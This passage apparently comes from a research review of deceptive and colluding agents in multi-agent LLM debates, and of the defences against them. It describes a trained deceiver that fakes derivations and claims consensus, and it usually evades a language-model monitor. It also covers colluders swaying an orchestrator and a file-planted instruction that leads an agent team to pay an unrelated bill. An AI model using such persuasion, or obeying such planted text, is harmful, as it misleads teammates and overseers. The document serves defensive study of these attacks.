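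The 2-point difference between the random mover and the prompted deceiver is too small to be meaningful. Each figure is the average of five batches of 200 games, and the standard deviation between batches was 8.2 points for the random mover and 10.8 for the prompted deceiver. The undisturbed batches had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. With 200 independent games per batch it would be about 3.5, so something besides chance in individual games differed between batches. The trained deceiver's result is more reliable because its average was much lower and its batches had a standard deviation of only 4.2 points.

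Part of the trained deceiver's advantage came from its messages. Ju and colleagues also trained a version that chose only the positions and left the wording to another model. Agreement was 23.2% with this version, about the same as with the extreme mover, which follows a fixed rule. Agreement dropped to 14.0% when training covered the messages as well.

The tie between noise and prompted deception also looks like a peculiarity of the main model. When Ju and colleagues repeated the unfiltered game with six other models as the honest agents, the prompted deceiver did more harm than the random mover on five of them and tied on the sixth:

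| Honest agents' model | No disruptive member | Random mover | Extreme mover | Prompted deceiver | Trained deceiver |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8% | 63.9% | 59.0% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5% | 61.3% | 45.0% | 43.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | 53.0% | 49.5% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.1% | 71.5% | 56.7% | 56.1% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.6% | 73.8% | 70.6% | 59.4% | 47.3% |
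| Gemma-3-12B | 94.1% | 78.5% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 75.3% |

Averaged over the six models, agreement fell by about 24 points with the random mover, 31 with the extreme mover, 36 with the prompted deceiver and 50 with the trained one. The difference may have been hidden in the main model because its agents agreed in fewer than half of their games even without a disruptor, which left less room for one disruptor to do more damage than another. The trained deceiver had practised only against the main model, which may be why it was slightly weaker than the prompted one on Qwen2.5-14B and had little effect on Gemma.

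### Why the filter stops noise better than argument

Under W-MSR, agreement was 66.1% with the random mover and 46.9% with the prompted deceiver. This 19-point gap was not present without W-MSR.

In this version of the filter, each honest agent discards the lowest and highest of its three neighbours' positions, along with their messages, and reads only the middle one. A random mover often lands outside the range of the honest agents, and then none of them reads its message. If it lands between them, they may read its message, but a proposal in the middle tends to draw them together. A deceiver can stay inside the range and use its message to keep them apart. Ju and colleagues print one exchange in which the disruptive agent suggests that everyone wait at 11 so that the furthest agent doesn't have to travel far, and then proposes splitting up "to cover more ground".

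The extreme mover remained harmful even though the filter nearly always removes its position. A small example suggests why. Suppose the honest agents stand at 4, 7 and 11 and the extreme mover at 20. The agent at 7 receives 4, 11 and 20 and reads only the 11. The agent at 11 receives 4, 7 and 20 and reads only the 7. No agent reads the 20, but its presence changes which honest message each agent reads. Here, the agents at 7 and 11 each head for the other's position.

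The 66.1% is higher than the 45.8% that undisturbed teams reached without a filter. The W-MSR row has no undisturbed run to compare with, so this difference doesn't show that random noise helped. The filter may make agreement easier, as a similar one did for Anand and Pappas. CP-WBFT clearly had this effect, raising undisturbed agreement from 45.8% to 71.5%, while SAC lowered it to 25.1%. Under SAC, the random mover, the extreme mover and the prompted deceiver did not lower agreement further, but the trained deceiver cut it almost in half.

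The effect also depended on the deceiver's place in the network. In a six-agent star network, the trained deceiver lowered agreement from 24.1% to 1.8% when it was at the centre. When it was at the edge of a star with a stubborn honest agent at the centre, agreement rose slightly, from 80.4% to 88.1%. More time helped only a little. In groups of four to eight honest agents, 62% to 66% of disrupted games had still not reached agreement after 50 rounds, compared with 35% to 48% of undisrupted games.

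Like the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, this game measures whether the agents agree, not whether their answer is true. An agent can disrupt such a game just by being erratic, so this is the kind of test in which random errors are most likely to do as much harm as deception. A deceiver also cannot use it to lead the team to a particular wrong answer.

### A debate with a right answer

In the second experiment by Ju and colleagues, three honest agents and one deceiver discussed each of 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, for three rounds. Only the honest agents' final answers counted, so the deceiver could do harm only by changing what they believed. A program picked the deceiver's wrong option at random and kept it fixed for the whole debate. Each deceiver took part in 1,200 debates.

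P-RL, a trained persuader, was the strongest of the previous attacks. Two other trained persuaders lowered accuracy to 60.1% and 53.5%. The monitor in the table is a language model that read each finished discussion and either named one agent as the adversary or named none.

| Deceptive agent | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor identified the deceiver | Wrong option won and the deceiver went unidentified |
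| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| Attack from Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% | 33.5% |
| Attack from Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| P-RL | 42.8% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Deceiver trained by Ju and colleagues | 25.4% | 13.0% | 68.5% |

This half of the study has no control in which the fourth member gives a random answer, states a wrong option without defending it, or makes an honest mistake. The nearest comparison is an untrained model given the same wrong option and the same instruction to deceive. It lowered accuracy by 7.9 points, to 61.0%. Some of that loss may come from the other members simply seeing a wrong answer, but the experiment cannot show how much.

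The team scored 61.0% with the untrained deceiver and 25.4% with the trained one. Both deceivers had the same seat, the same number of turns and the same wrong options, from which a program picked the falsehoods at random, so the difference comes from what they wrote. This effect of skill accounts for 35.6 of the 43.5 points that the team lost.

Ju and colleagues found that the trained deceiver had learned to present a derivation that seemed to support its answer, state that answer confidently, and claim that the group already agreed. When the agents had to find the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in Python, the deceiver wrote that the numbers add up to 12 and announced a final consensus on that option, although the other three agents had all answered 10. One honest agent then agreed with "Agent 2's calculation" and changed its answer to 12. Like the appeals to company policy that Xie and colleagues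 tested, a claimed consensus gives the reader a reason to accept a statement without checking it.

The honest agents were designed to be easy to influence. One was told to be extremely suggestible, and the two neutral agents were told to balance their own reasoning against their teammates' arguments. All three had to answer with one to three sentences and an option letter. The suggestible agent explains only part of the collapse in accuracy. Overall accuracy was 25.4%, so the two neutral agents averaged at most 38%, which assumes the suggestible agent got every question wrong.

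The attack also lowered accuracy by 38 to 53 points on questions about misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine, drawn from four sets outside its training material. It kept 89% and 94% of its effect under two rewordings of the honest agents' instructions.

### Detection and recovery

The monitor identified the trained deceiver in 13.0% of debates. It also accused an agent in 20.5% of debates with no deceiver. An accusation counts as a detection only if it names the right one of four agents, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If the monitor had accused agents at random in 20.5% of debates, it would have named the deceiver in about 5%, so it did better than chance. However, an operator who acted on its accusations would remove many honest agents and miss most of the deceivers.

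More harmful deceivers were not always easier to spot. P-RL did much more damage than the two prompted attacks, and the monitor caught it about twice as often as it caught them. But the trained deceiver did the most damage and was caught least often. The monitor ran on the same model as the honest agents and did not have the correct answers, so an argument that convinced those agents could well convince the monitor too.

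The three filters recovered only part of the accuracy lost in the debates. Accuracy under attack rose from 25.4% to 46.1% with a version of W-MSR that hides the dissenting answer with the least support, to 36.8% with SAC, and to 32.3% with CP-WBFT. These gains are about 48%, 26% and 16% of the lost points, by the recovery measure used earlier.

Training the honest agents on examples of the attack worked far better, raising accuracy under attack to 68.8%. The training rewarded an agent for giving the same answer under attack as it had given on the same question without one, whether or not that answer was right. Accuracy without an attack also rose slightly, to 71.3%, which suggests that the agents had not learned to ignore good advice. They also resisted P-RL, which was not used in their training, scoring 68.1% against it. However, the deceiver had no chance to adapt to the trained agents,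 so these figures may overstate how well they would hold up against one that did.

### Colluders who convert almost nobody

The results of *MADBench*, a collection of attacks on debate (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), seem to point the other way. Five agents running on GPT-4o answered factual questions using a document search, read one another's reports, and revised once. An orchestrator, a further agent that assigns the task, then read the reports and chose the final answer.

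Liu and colleagues replaced the instructions of up to three agents. In the colluding mode, the malicious agents all argued for the same wrong answer. In the independent mode, each chose its own wrong answer. In the inconsistent mode, each sent different first answers to different teammates. The table gives the share of tasks that the team solved without an attack but got wrong with one.

| Malicious agents out of five | Colluding | Independent | Inconsistent |
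| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 14.8% | 7.5% | not tested |
| 2 | 17.0% | 11.3% | not tested |
| 3 | 28.3% | 11.3% | 5.7% |

Three colluders did two and a half times as much damage as three independent agents, as one would expect if matching errors are harder to outvote than scattered ones. But the counts are small. The percentages fit a base of about 53 tasks, so 28.3% would be 15 tasks and 11.3% would be six. The two modes differed by about four tasks even with a single malicious agent, which had nobody to collude with. Liu and colleagues note that the modes also differed in their prompts, report formats and delivery rules.

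The inconsistent mode, a textbook Byzantine fault, did the least damage to answers. Sending each teammate a different answer splits support among several wrong answers, and the orchestrator later sees all the final reports together.

In every mode, at most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one, so the colluders won mainly by influencing the orchestrator. One question was which film ranks first at the worldwide box office, and three colluders answered *Avengers: Endgame*. The two honest agents began with the right answer, *Avatar*, searched again, and reported that the evidence was unclear. The orchestrator then chose *Endgame* because most of the agents had named it.

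The honest agents in this example stopped defending the right answer, though they did not adopt the wrong one. A count of changes from right to wrong answers can understate this effect. It also doesn't distinguish agents that resist bad arguments from agents that rarely respond to any argument. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) separates the two by measuring how often honest agents revise their answers and what share of those revisions is harmful.

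Debaters seem to change their answers rarely, whoever is arguing with them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) found that members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns when they all had the same information, even if one was instructed to oppose another. The low rate in *MADBench* may therefore reflect a general tendency to keep an answer more than an ability to recognize deception.

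Agents were less steady when deciding what to do. In one banking task, the user asked only for an address update, but text planted in a file told the agents to read an unrelated bill. At first, two of the five agents recommended paying the bill. After one round of discussion, all five did, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent that read the same bill only updated the address. No agent in the team was instructed to deceive, so honest agents had talked one another into the payment.

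*MADBench* also allows a rough comparison between deceivers and misinformed agents. When Liu and colleagues planted false documents in the search results of three honest agents out of five, the team got 60.4% of its previously solved factual tasks wrong, about twice the 28.3% it got wrong with three colluders. One likely reason is that the misinformed agents could cite a document as evidence, which the orchestrator weighs. The planted documents also contained instructions to adopt the stated result and pass it on. Becker and colleagues found that even a single misinformed agent persuades its teammates in a debate, although a majority vote would have overruled it.

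### Skill, strength and the final decision

A single prompted deceiver had a similar, modest effect in both studies, although their headline figures seem to conflict. In the debates of Ju and colleagues, an untrained model instructed to deceive lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 61.0%, a net loss of 11% of the right answers. In *MADBench*, one malicious agent turned 7.5% or 14.8% of right answers wrong, depending on the mode. The trained deceiver had a much larger effect, making the honest majority lose at least 63% of its right answers. Liu and colleagues used only prompted agents, and they acknowledge that better proposals and supporting evidence might convert more of the honest ones.

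Model strength also matters. When Liu and colleagues ran the whole team, including the colluders, on newer models, the success rate of three colluders fell from 28.3% with GPT-4o to 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra. The honest agents and the orchestrator therefore gained more from the upgrade than the colluders did. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Models that reason at length before answering hold their initial beliefs more firmly, but they also become much more persuasive when others can read their reasoning.

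Stronger models do not make every kind of team safer. In the experiments by McAllister and colleagues, deceptive engineers did more damage as their models grew, until a later agent could repair the code. Without that repair, a chain of agents depends on the deceiver's work, whereas each honest agent in a debate makes its own attempt at the question. The honest agents in the debates run by Ju and colleagues used a model with only 9 billion parameters. Neither study tested a trained deceiver against a team as strong as GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the 25.4% figure shows what skilled persuasion can do to small models that answer briefly.

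Changing the honest agents' instructions can change the outcome even with the same model. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* paired a team leader with a misleading advisor and found that the leader's instructions strongly affected how often it rejected the advice. The leader's standard instructions already warned of misleading advice, while Ju and colleagues told their agents to take their teammates' arguments into account.

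The teams in the three debate studies reached decisions in different ways, which determines whom a deceiver has to persuade. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, the adversary had one of three votes, so it needed to persuade only one honest agent. In the study by Ju and colleagues, the adversary had no vote and had to persuade two of the three honest agents. In *MADBench*, three colluders would have won every simple majority vote without persuading anyone, but the orchestrator compared the evidence and overruled them in more than 70% of cases. This arrangement leaves the whole decision to the orchestrator. When Liu and colleagues gave the orchestrator malicious instructions, every previously correct answer became wrong.

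## Trials of reviewing agents and of judging sources over time

In *MADBench*, the orchestrator weighs the agents' reports only after the agents have influenced one another. A reviewer checks messages before other agents use them, so it can stop an error sooner, but only if it recognizes the error. An agent that deals with the same source many times can also track how often that source contradicts the others.

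### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can recognize an error from a visible irregularity, from independent knowledge of the subject, or by running a test. In the web-shop team, a reviewer can reject the broken line `return total >=` without knowing anything about the shop. To reject `return total > 50`, it must either have learned the shop's rule from someone other than the coder, or run the function on an order of exactly 50 euros and know what the result should be. A competent deceiver avoids visible irregularities, so the reviewer has to rely on independent knowledge or tests.

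An irregularity helps only if an agent acts on it, and in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the teams usually didn't. The failures the researchers labelled "incorrect verification" called for very different checks. Depending on the run, the verifier should have checked where a claimed fact came from, what state the outside system was actually in, or whether the task it was checking was the one the user had set. An independent judge and a new check of the outside system's state would together have covered most of the failures.

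The programs that grade agents also make mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) audits these programs in six benchmarks by writing trial solutions and running the programs on them. In one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. In another, τ²-bench, the programs for 33 of 146 tasks rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that did nearly the right thing. One program accepted an analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times. Most of the defects made the programs too lenient. A deceptive agent would try to submit work that is nearly right, so a test that catches crude failures may offer little protection against deception.

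### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps much less against targeted falsehoods than against random errors. Suppose, using invented rates, that a reviewer catches 90% of random errors and 40% of targeted falsehoods. If a second reviewer is equally good and its misses are independent of the first one's, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of random errors get past both, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of targeted falsehoods. If the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one misses, it catches nothing more.

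| Errors that get through | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers | Two with identical blind spots |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Random errors | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Targeted falsehoods | 60% | 36% | 60% |

Real pairs of reviewers probably fall between the last two columns. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying agents' claims, cites earlier work on more than 350 language models. When two of those models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models of the same family agreed more often, and a deceiver that knows which model the reviewers run on could choose falsehoods that this model tends to accept.

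Nine independent reviewers would bring the targeted falsehoods down to about 1%, but they would also stop many sound messages. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound messages and one objection stops a message, the nine together stop 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% of the sound ones. If falsehoods are rare, most of a single reviewer's alarms are false too. Out of 1,000 messages with 20 targeted falsehoods, it catches 8 falsehoods and flags 49 sound messages, so about six in seven alarms are false. False alarms can also lead to new errors. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents sometimes spoil correct work when someone wrongly accuses them of a mistake.

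*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) varies the reviewer while another agent does the work. A mid-tier reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 points and made no correct answers wrong. The weakest reviewer changed none of the 100 final answers, yet it doubled the text the models had to process. It also made no correct answers wrong, so a low rate of damage can simply mean that a reviewer has no effect. The paper adds that agents reviewing their own work may likewise look safe only because they seldom revise anything.

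Teams can also fail to act on good criticism. The same paper describes an experiment by other researchers in which a dedicated reviewer's objections were right more often than those of agents in an open discussion (a precision of 0.861 against 0.644). The team with the reviewer still did worse, because the reviewer's objections were less likely to change the final answer.

### Tool faults and plausible wrong outputs

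In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (June 2026) separate errors that are immediately apparent from those that aren't. They simulated 100 tasks that require tools, such as looking up an order or estimating a shipping cost. The orchestrator is a control program that runs the tools and handles failures, so the study concerns recovery within one agent's work, not debate within a team.

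In the first experiment, the tools failed in ways the "self-healing" program could detect. They timed out, became unavailable, or returned malformed, partial, outdated, contradictory or reformatted results. The program identifies the likely cause and picks a matching repair. For example, it retries after a timeout but searches again if the information is out of date. A verifier then checks the result. The program completed 98.8% of tasks, compared with 94.5% for a program that only retries and 70.1% for one that doesn't try to recover. When only one recovery attempt was allowed, the gap was wider, with self-healing completing 94.0% of tasks and retrying 85.3%.

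In the second experiment, a tool's correct output could be replaced with a wrong one in the right format, which raised no error message. The two experiments give very different pictures of the verifier's value:

| Measure | Without the verifier | With the verifier |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Detectable faults: tasks completed | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Plausible wrong outputs: tasks completed | 82.4% | 100% |
| Plausible wrong outputs: silent failures | 17.6% | 0% |

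(The 99.3% is higher than the 98.8% above because the two figures come from separate sets of runs.)

Removing the verifier made no difference to how detectable faults were handled, because an error message or a failed format check had already started the repair. A plausible wrong output triggers neither, so repair starts only if the verifier rejects it. The programs that retried or made a new plan did only slightly better than self-healing without the verifier, with silent failures in 13.2% to 15.5% of runs. These rates are shares of all completed runs, including those without a fault. Zhou and colleagues count silent failures as a share of failed runs, which would give 100% for every program without a verifier.

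Detecting a fault did not guarantee a repair. An orchestrator can detect that a tool is down, for example, but have no other tool to use instead. Among runs with at least one detectable fault, self-healing completed every task affected by outdated or contradictory information, but only 79.3% of those affected by a timeout and 75.3% of those affected by an unavailable tool.

The verifier scored perfectly largely because the simulated tools had known correct outputs and the wrong outputs followed fixed templates. Suresh Babu and Agrawal warn against expecting the same result elsewhere. They also ran a small check in which a live language model chose the tools and wrote the answers. With the verifier on, the system detected a fault in 14 of 30 runs, up from 6, but completed tasks rose only from 29 to 30. Nobody chose the wrong outputs to mislead or defended them, so the verifier never had to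 resist an argument.

### Correcting planted misinformation

Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a reviewer called ARGUS against targeted falsehoods. They built MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks, and planted misinformation by three routes in teams running on four models. The attacks lowered average task success from 87.47% to 67.70%. ARGUS, which needs no training, looks for misinformation in the messages between agents, reasoning about the goals involved, and then corrects what it finds.

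ARGUS raised task success under attack by about 10.33%, according to the abstract. This appears to be a relative gain, because the detailed results show a rise of about 7 percentage points, or about a third of the performance lost to the attack. ARGUS also lowered "misinformation toxicity", a score for the influence of the planted content, by about 28%.

ARGUS works only on falsehoods that contradict the model's existing knowledge. It might correct a false statement about chemistry, but not one about whether a particular shop ships free at 50 euros. The false claims about company policy in the experiments by Xie and colleagues would pose the same difficulty. Li and colleagues warn of excessive intervention but give no false-alarm rate. They do provide some evidence that a defence can do harm, since G-Safeguard, a rival method that isolates suspicious agents, lowered task success on two of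 the four models.

*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGUS and other defences against attackers that work together. Five agents discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. Two of them were deceivers promoting the same wrong answer. In the cooperative attack, each deceiver read its ally's latest argument and judged its strength. It endorsed a strong argument, to make the wrong answer look like the consensus, and replaced a weak one with a new argument for the same answer.

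Their own defence, STAR, works on single sentences:

1. A language model checks each sentence of an agent's reply and states how confident it is in its verdict, from 0 to 1.
2. It writes a correction for every sentence that it judges false.
3. The program adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences and treats the agent as suspicious if the total exceeds 0.3.
4. It puts the corrections into a suspicious agent's reply before the other agents read it.
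5. It leaves suspicious agents out of the final vote.

The table shows the share of questions the team answered correctly, averaged over three models and three 400-question sets on general knowledge, common sense and logic. Challenger and Inspector are the two defences by Huang and colleagues. Where Luo and colleagues measured it, the last column gives the amount of text the models processed, as a multiple of the amount without a defence.

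| Defence | Deceivers working separately | Deceivers cooperating | Text processed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% | 1.00 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% | 1.40 |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% | 7.66 |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% | – |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% | – |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% | 2.03 |

Cooperation lowered the undefended team's performance by another 5.3 points, but with STAR the difference almost disappeared. STAR's average gain was 36.76 percentage points (the abstract writes it as a percentage).

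Most of this gain came from correcting messages before the other agents read them. Against cooperating deceivers, the team got 62.7% of questions right when STAR corrected messages but let suspicious agents vote, and 42.5% when it excluded suspicious agents but did not correct their messages. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a persuasive liar did far more harm through its influence on others than through its own vote.

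STAR had no clear advantage over G-Safeguard on the logic questions. One likely reason is that a fallacious argument can consist of sentences that are each true. In an example from Luo and colleagues, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium, and the deceiver argues for "building" instead of "concert". STAR accepted the first two sentences, which correctly state that the building needs power for lighting and sound. It rejected the conclusion with a confidence of 0.40, not far above the threshold. Its correction stated that the band needed the electricity for the concert, which revealed the answer. The checking model was in effect a sixth solver, and Luo and colleagues did not measure how well the team would do by adopting that model's answer.

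The study reveals little about the harm done by false alarms. Luo and colleagues report a "detection accuracy" above 70%, which is the share of deceivers that STAR found and doesn't count the honest agents it wrongly suspected. STAR could flag up to three agents per round, although only two were deceptive. A single mistaken verdict can be enough to discredit an honest agent. If the checking model wrongly rejected 5% of true sentences with a confidence above 0.3, for example, it would flag 23% of honest five-sentence replies. Luo and colleagues also did not run STAR on a team without deceivers, so some of the 36.76 points may come from correcting ordinary mistakes.

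### Uncertainty as a warning sign

A team can also look for signs of trouble in how a debate unfolds, without judging what the agents say. In *The Value of Variance* (February 2026), Tang, Meng and colleagues measured how unsettled each debate was by recording how often agents changed their answers, how often pairs of agents disagreed, and how uncertain the team's result was. The third measure combines the spread of answers, any disagreement left at the end, and how easily the result would change if one agent were missing. Teams of five agents debated questions on school mathematics, common misconceptions and common sense.

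In mathematics debates without an attack, the third measure averaged 0.67 when the team was wrong and 0.09 when it was right. Tang and colleagues then used AutoTransform, a tool by Huang and colleagues, to make a debater err covertly. Uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones, and up to 100% of the answers in the less uncertain half were right.

The teams reach this accuracy by leaving half the questions unanswered or passing them to someone else. With one debater covertly making errors, the teams were right on 58.7% of the questions about misconceptions. If a team gets 59 of 100 questions right and all 50 of the answers it keeps are right, it sets aside 41 wrong answers and 9 right ones. This is worthwhile if a person can look at the other 50 questions, but not if the team has to answer every question.

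The measures track disagreement rather than falsehood. Five agents form ten pairs, so a single dissenter disagrees with the other agent in four of them and the score is 0.4, whether the dissenter is the only agent that is wrong or the only one that is right. If a deceiver persuades every other agent, the final disagreement is zero, although the first measure still captures the agents' changes of mind. A false premise that all the agents share from the start may go undetected. The covert errors from AutoTransform did not have to support a common answer, so they were probably easier to detect this way than a falsehood that several deceivers agree on.

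Tang and colleagues also trained the agents, rewarding stable answers, agreement, and confident and correct results. The trained teams did much better both with and without an attack, but in mathematics they were hardly more resistant to the covert errors. One erring debater lowered the untrained teams' scores by 13.5 points and the trained teams' by 12.7. On the other two subjects, training roughly halved the loss, from 13.1 to 6.3 points and from 12.2 to 6.4. Ju and colleagues trained honest agents on examples of an attack, which removed nearly all of the loss from that attack.

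### A liar among four scouts

All of these reviewers judge messages within one task. A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) instead gives an agent a chance to learn whom to trust. The agent, called the listener, makes 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it cannot observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each report part of the truth, and their reports partly overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout may be unreliable.

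A listener may be unable to recognize a single false report, because when two scouts contradict each other about a road, it takes a third report to tell which of them is wrong. Over many decisions, however, the liar is repeatedly outvoted. Suppose the liar lies in 30% of its reports and two honest scouts cover the same road as the liar half the time. The chance of exposing the liar is 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% in any one decision, but 1 − 0.85¹² = 86% over 12 decisions. Once the listener has identified the liar, it can also discount the liar's reports that no other scout can check.

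Judging sources over time works less well when lies are rare. If the liar lies in only 5% of its reports, the chance of exposure over 12 decisions falls to 26%, again using illustrative numbers. A deceiver that stayed honest until the most important decision would enter it with a clean record. The scouts in Anthropic's test could not adapt like this because a script fixed how often they lied.

Anthropic compared its Claude models with two simple rules, one that averages every scout's reports and one that discards the lying scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts make the liar identifiable. Newer models came closer to the second rule in each of four scenarios. As the liar lied more often, routing accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

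A track record measures reliability, not intent. An honest scout with a faulty sensor would get the same bad record as a liar if its errors were as frequent and as relevant. If random errors are spread evenly over all four scouts, no scout stands out and the listener has nobody to exclude. Repeated dealings can therefore make a persistent liar's false reports easier to handle than the same number of scattered mistakes, although the listener can still outvote a scattered mistake whenever the reports overlap.

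### The cost of too much distrust

A listener that ignored everyone would avoid all lies but lose whatever the others know. Anthropic measured a related loss by dividing facts among four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each fact that favoured the better one was known to only one agent. After a discussion, the agents voted, and the group succeeded if a majority chose the better option.

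Groups running on Mythos 5 succeeded in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running on the other models succeeded in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the evidence was sufficient and the groups failed to combine it. Four agents voting at random would give the better option three or four votes in 31% of episodes, so the weaker models did little better than random voting, and some did worse.

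Distrust explains only part of these failures. Anthropic also points to facts that an agent never mentioned, or mentioned but did not press once the others seemed to agree. The test doesn't separate these causes, but it does show why a general instruction to be sceptical, which Becker and colleagues recommend as an easy first defence, could do harm. An agent with a decisive fact that nobody else can confirm looks much like a deceiver with an invented one. Anthropic argues that raising or lowering scepticism overall will fix one problem and worsen the other, and that trust has to depend on the source and the circumstances. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but still hear a lone witness.

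*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which the agent that holds the key evidence lies about it. One such agent was enough to undermine the group's ability to recover the facts, and honest agents could keep repeating the lie even after the liar had left. Adding observers without evidence of their own made the group less likely to settle on the false answer, but left it more uncertain rather than closer to the truth. The paper recommends recording where each claim came from and whether apparently separate reports share a source. A reviewer could then count three agents repeating one lie as a single report and check the original evidence where it exists.
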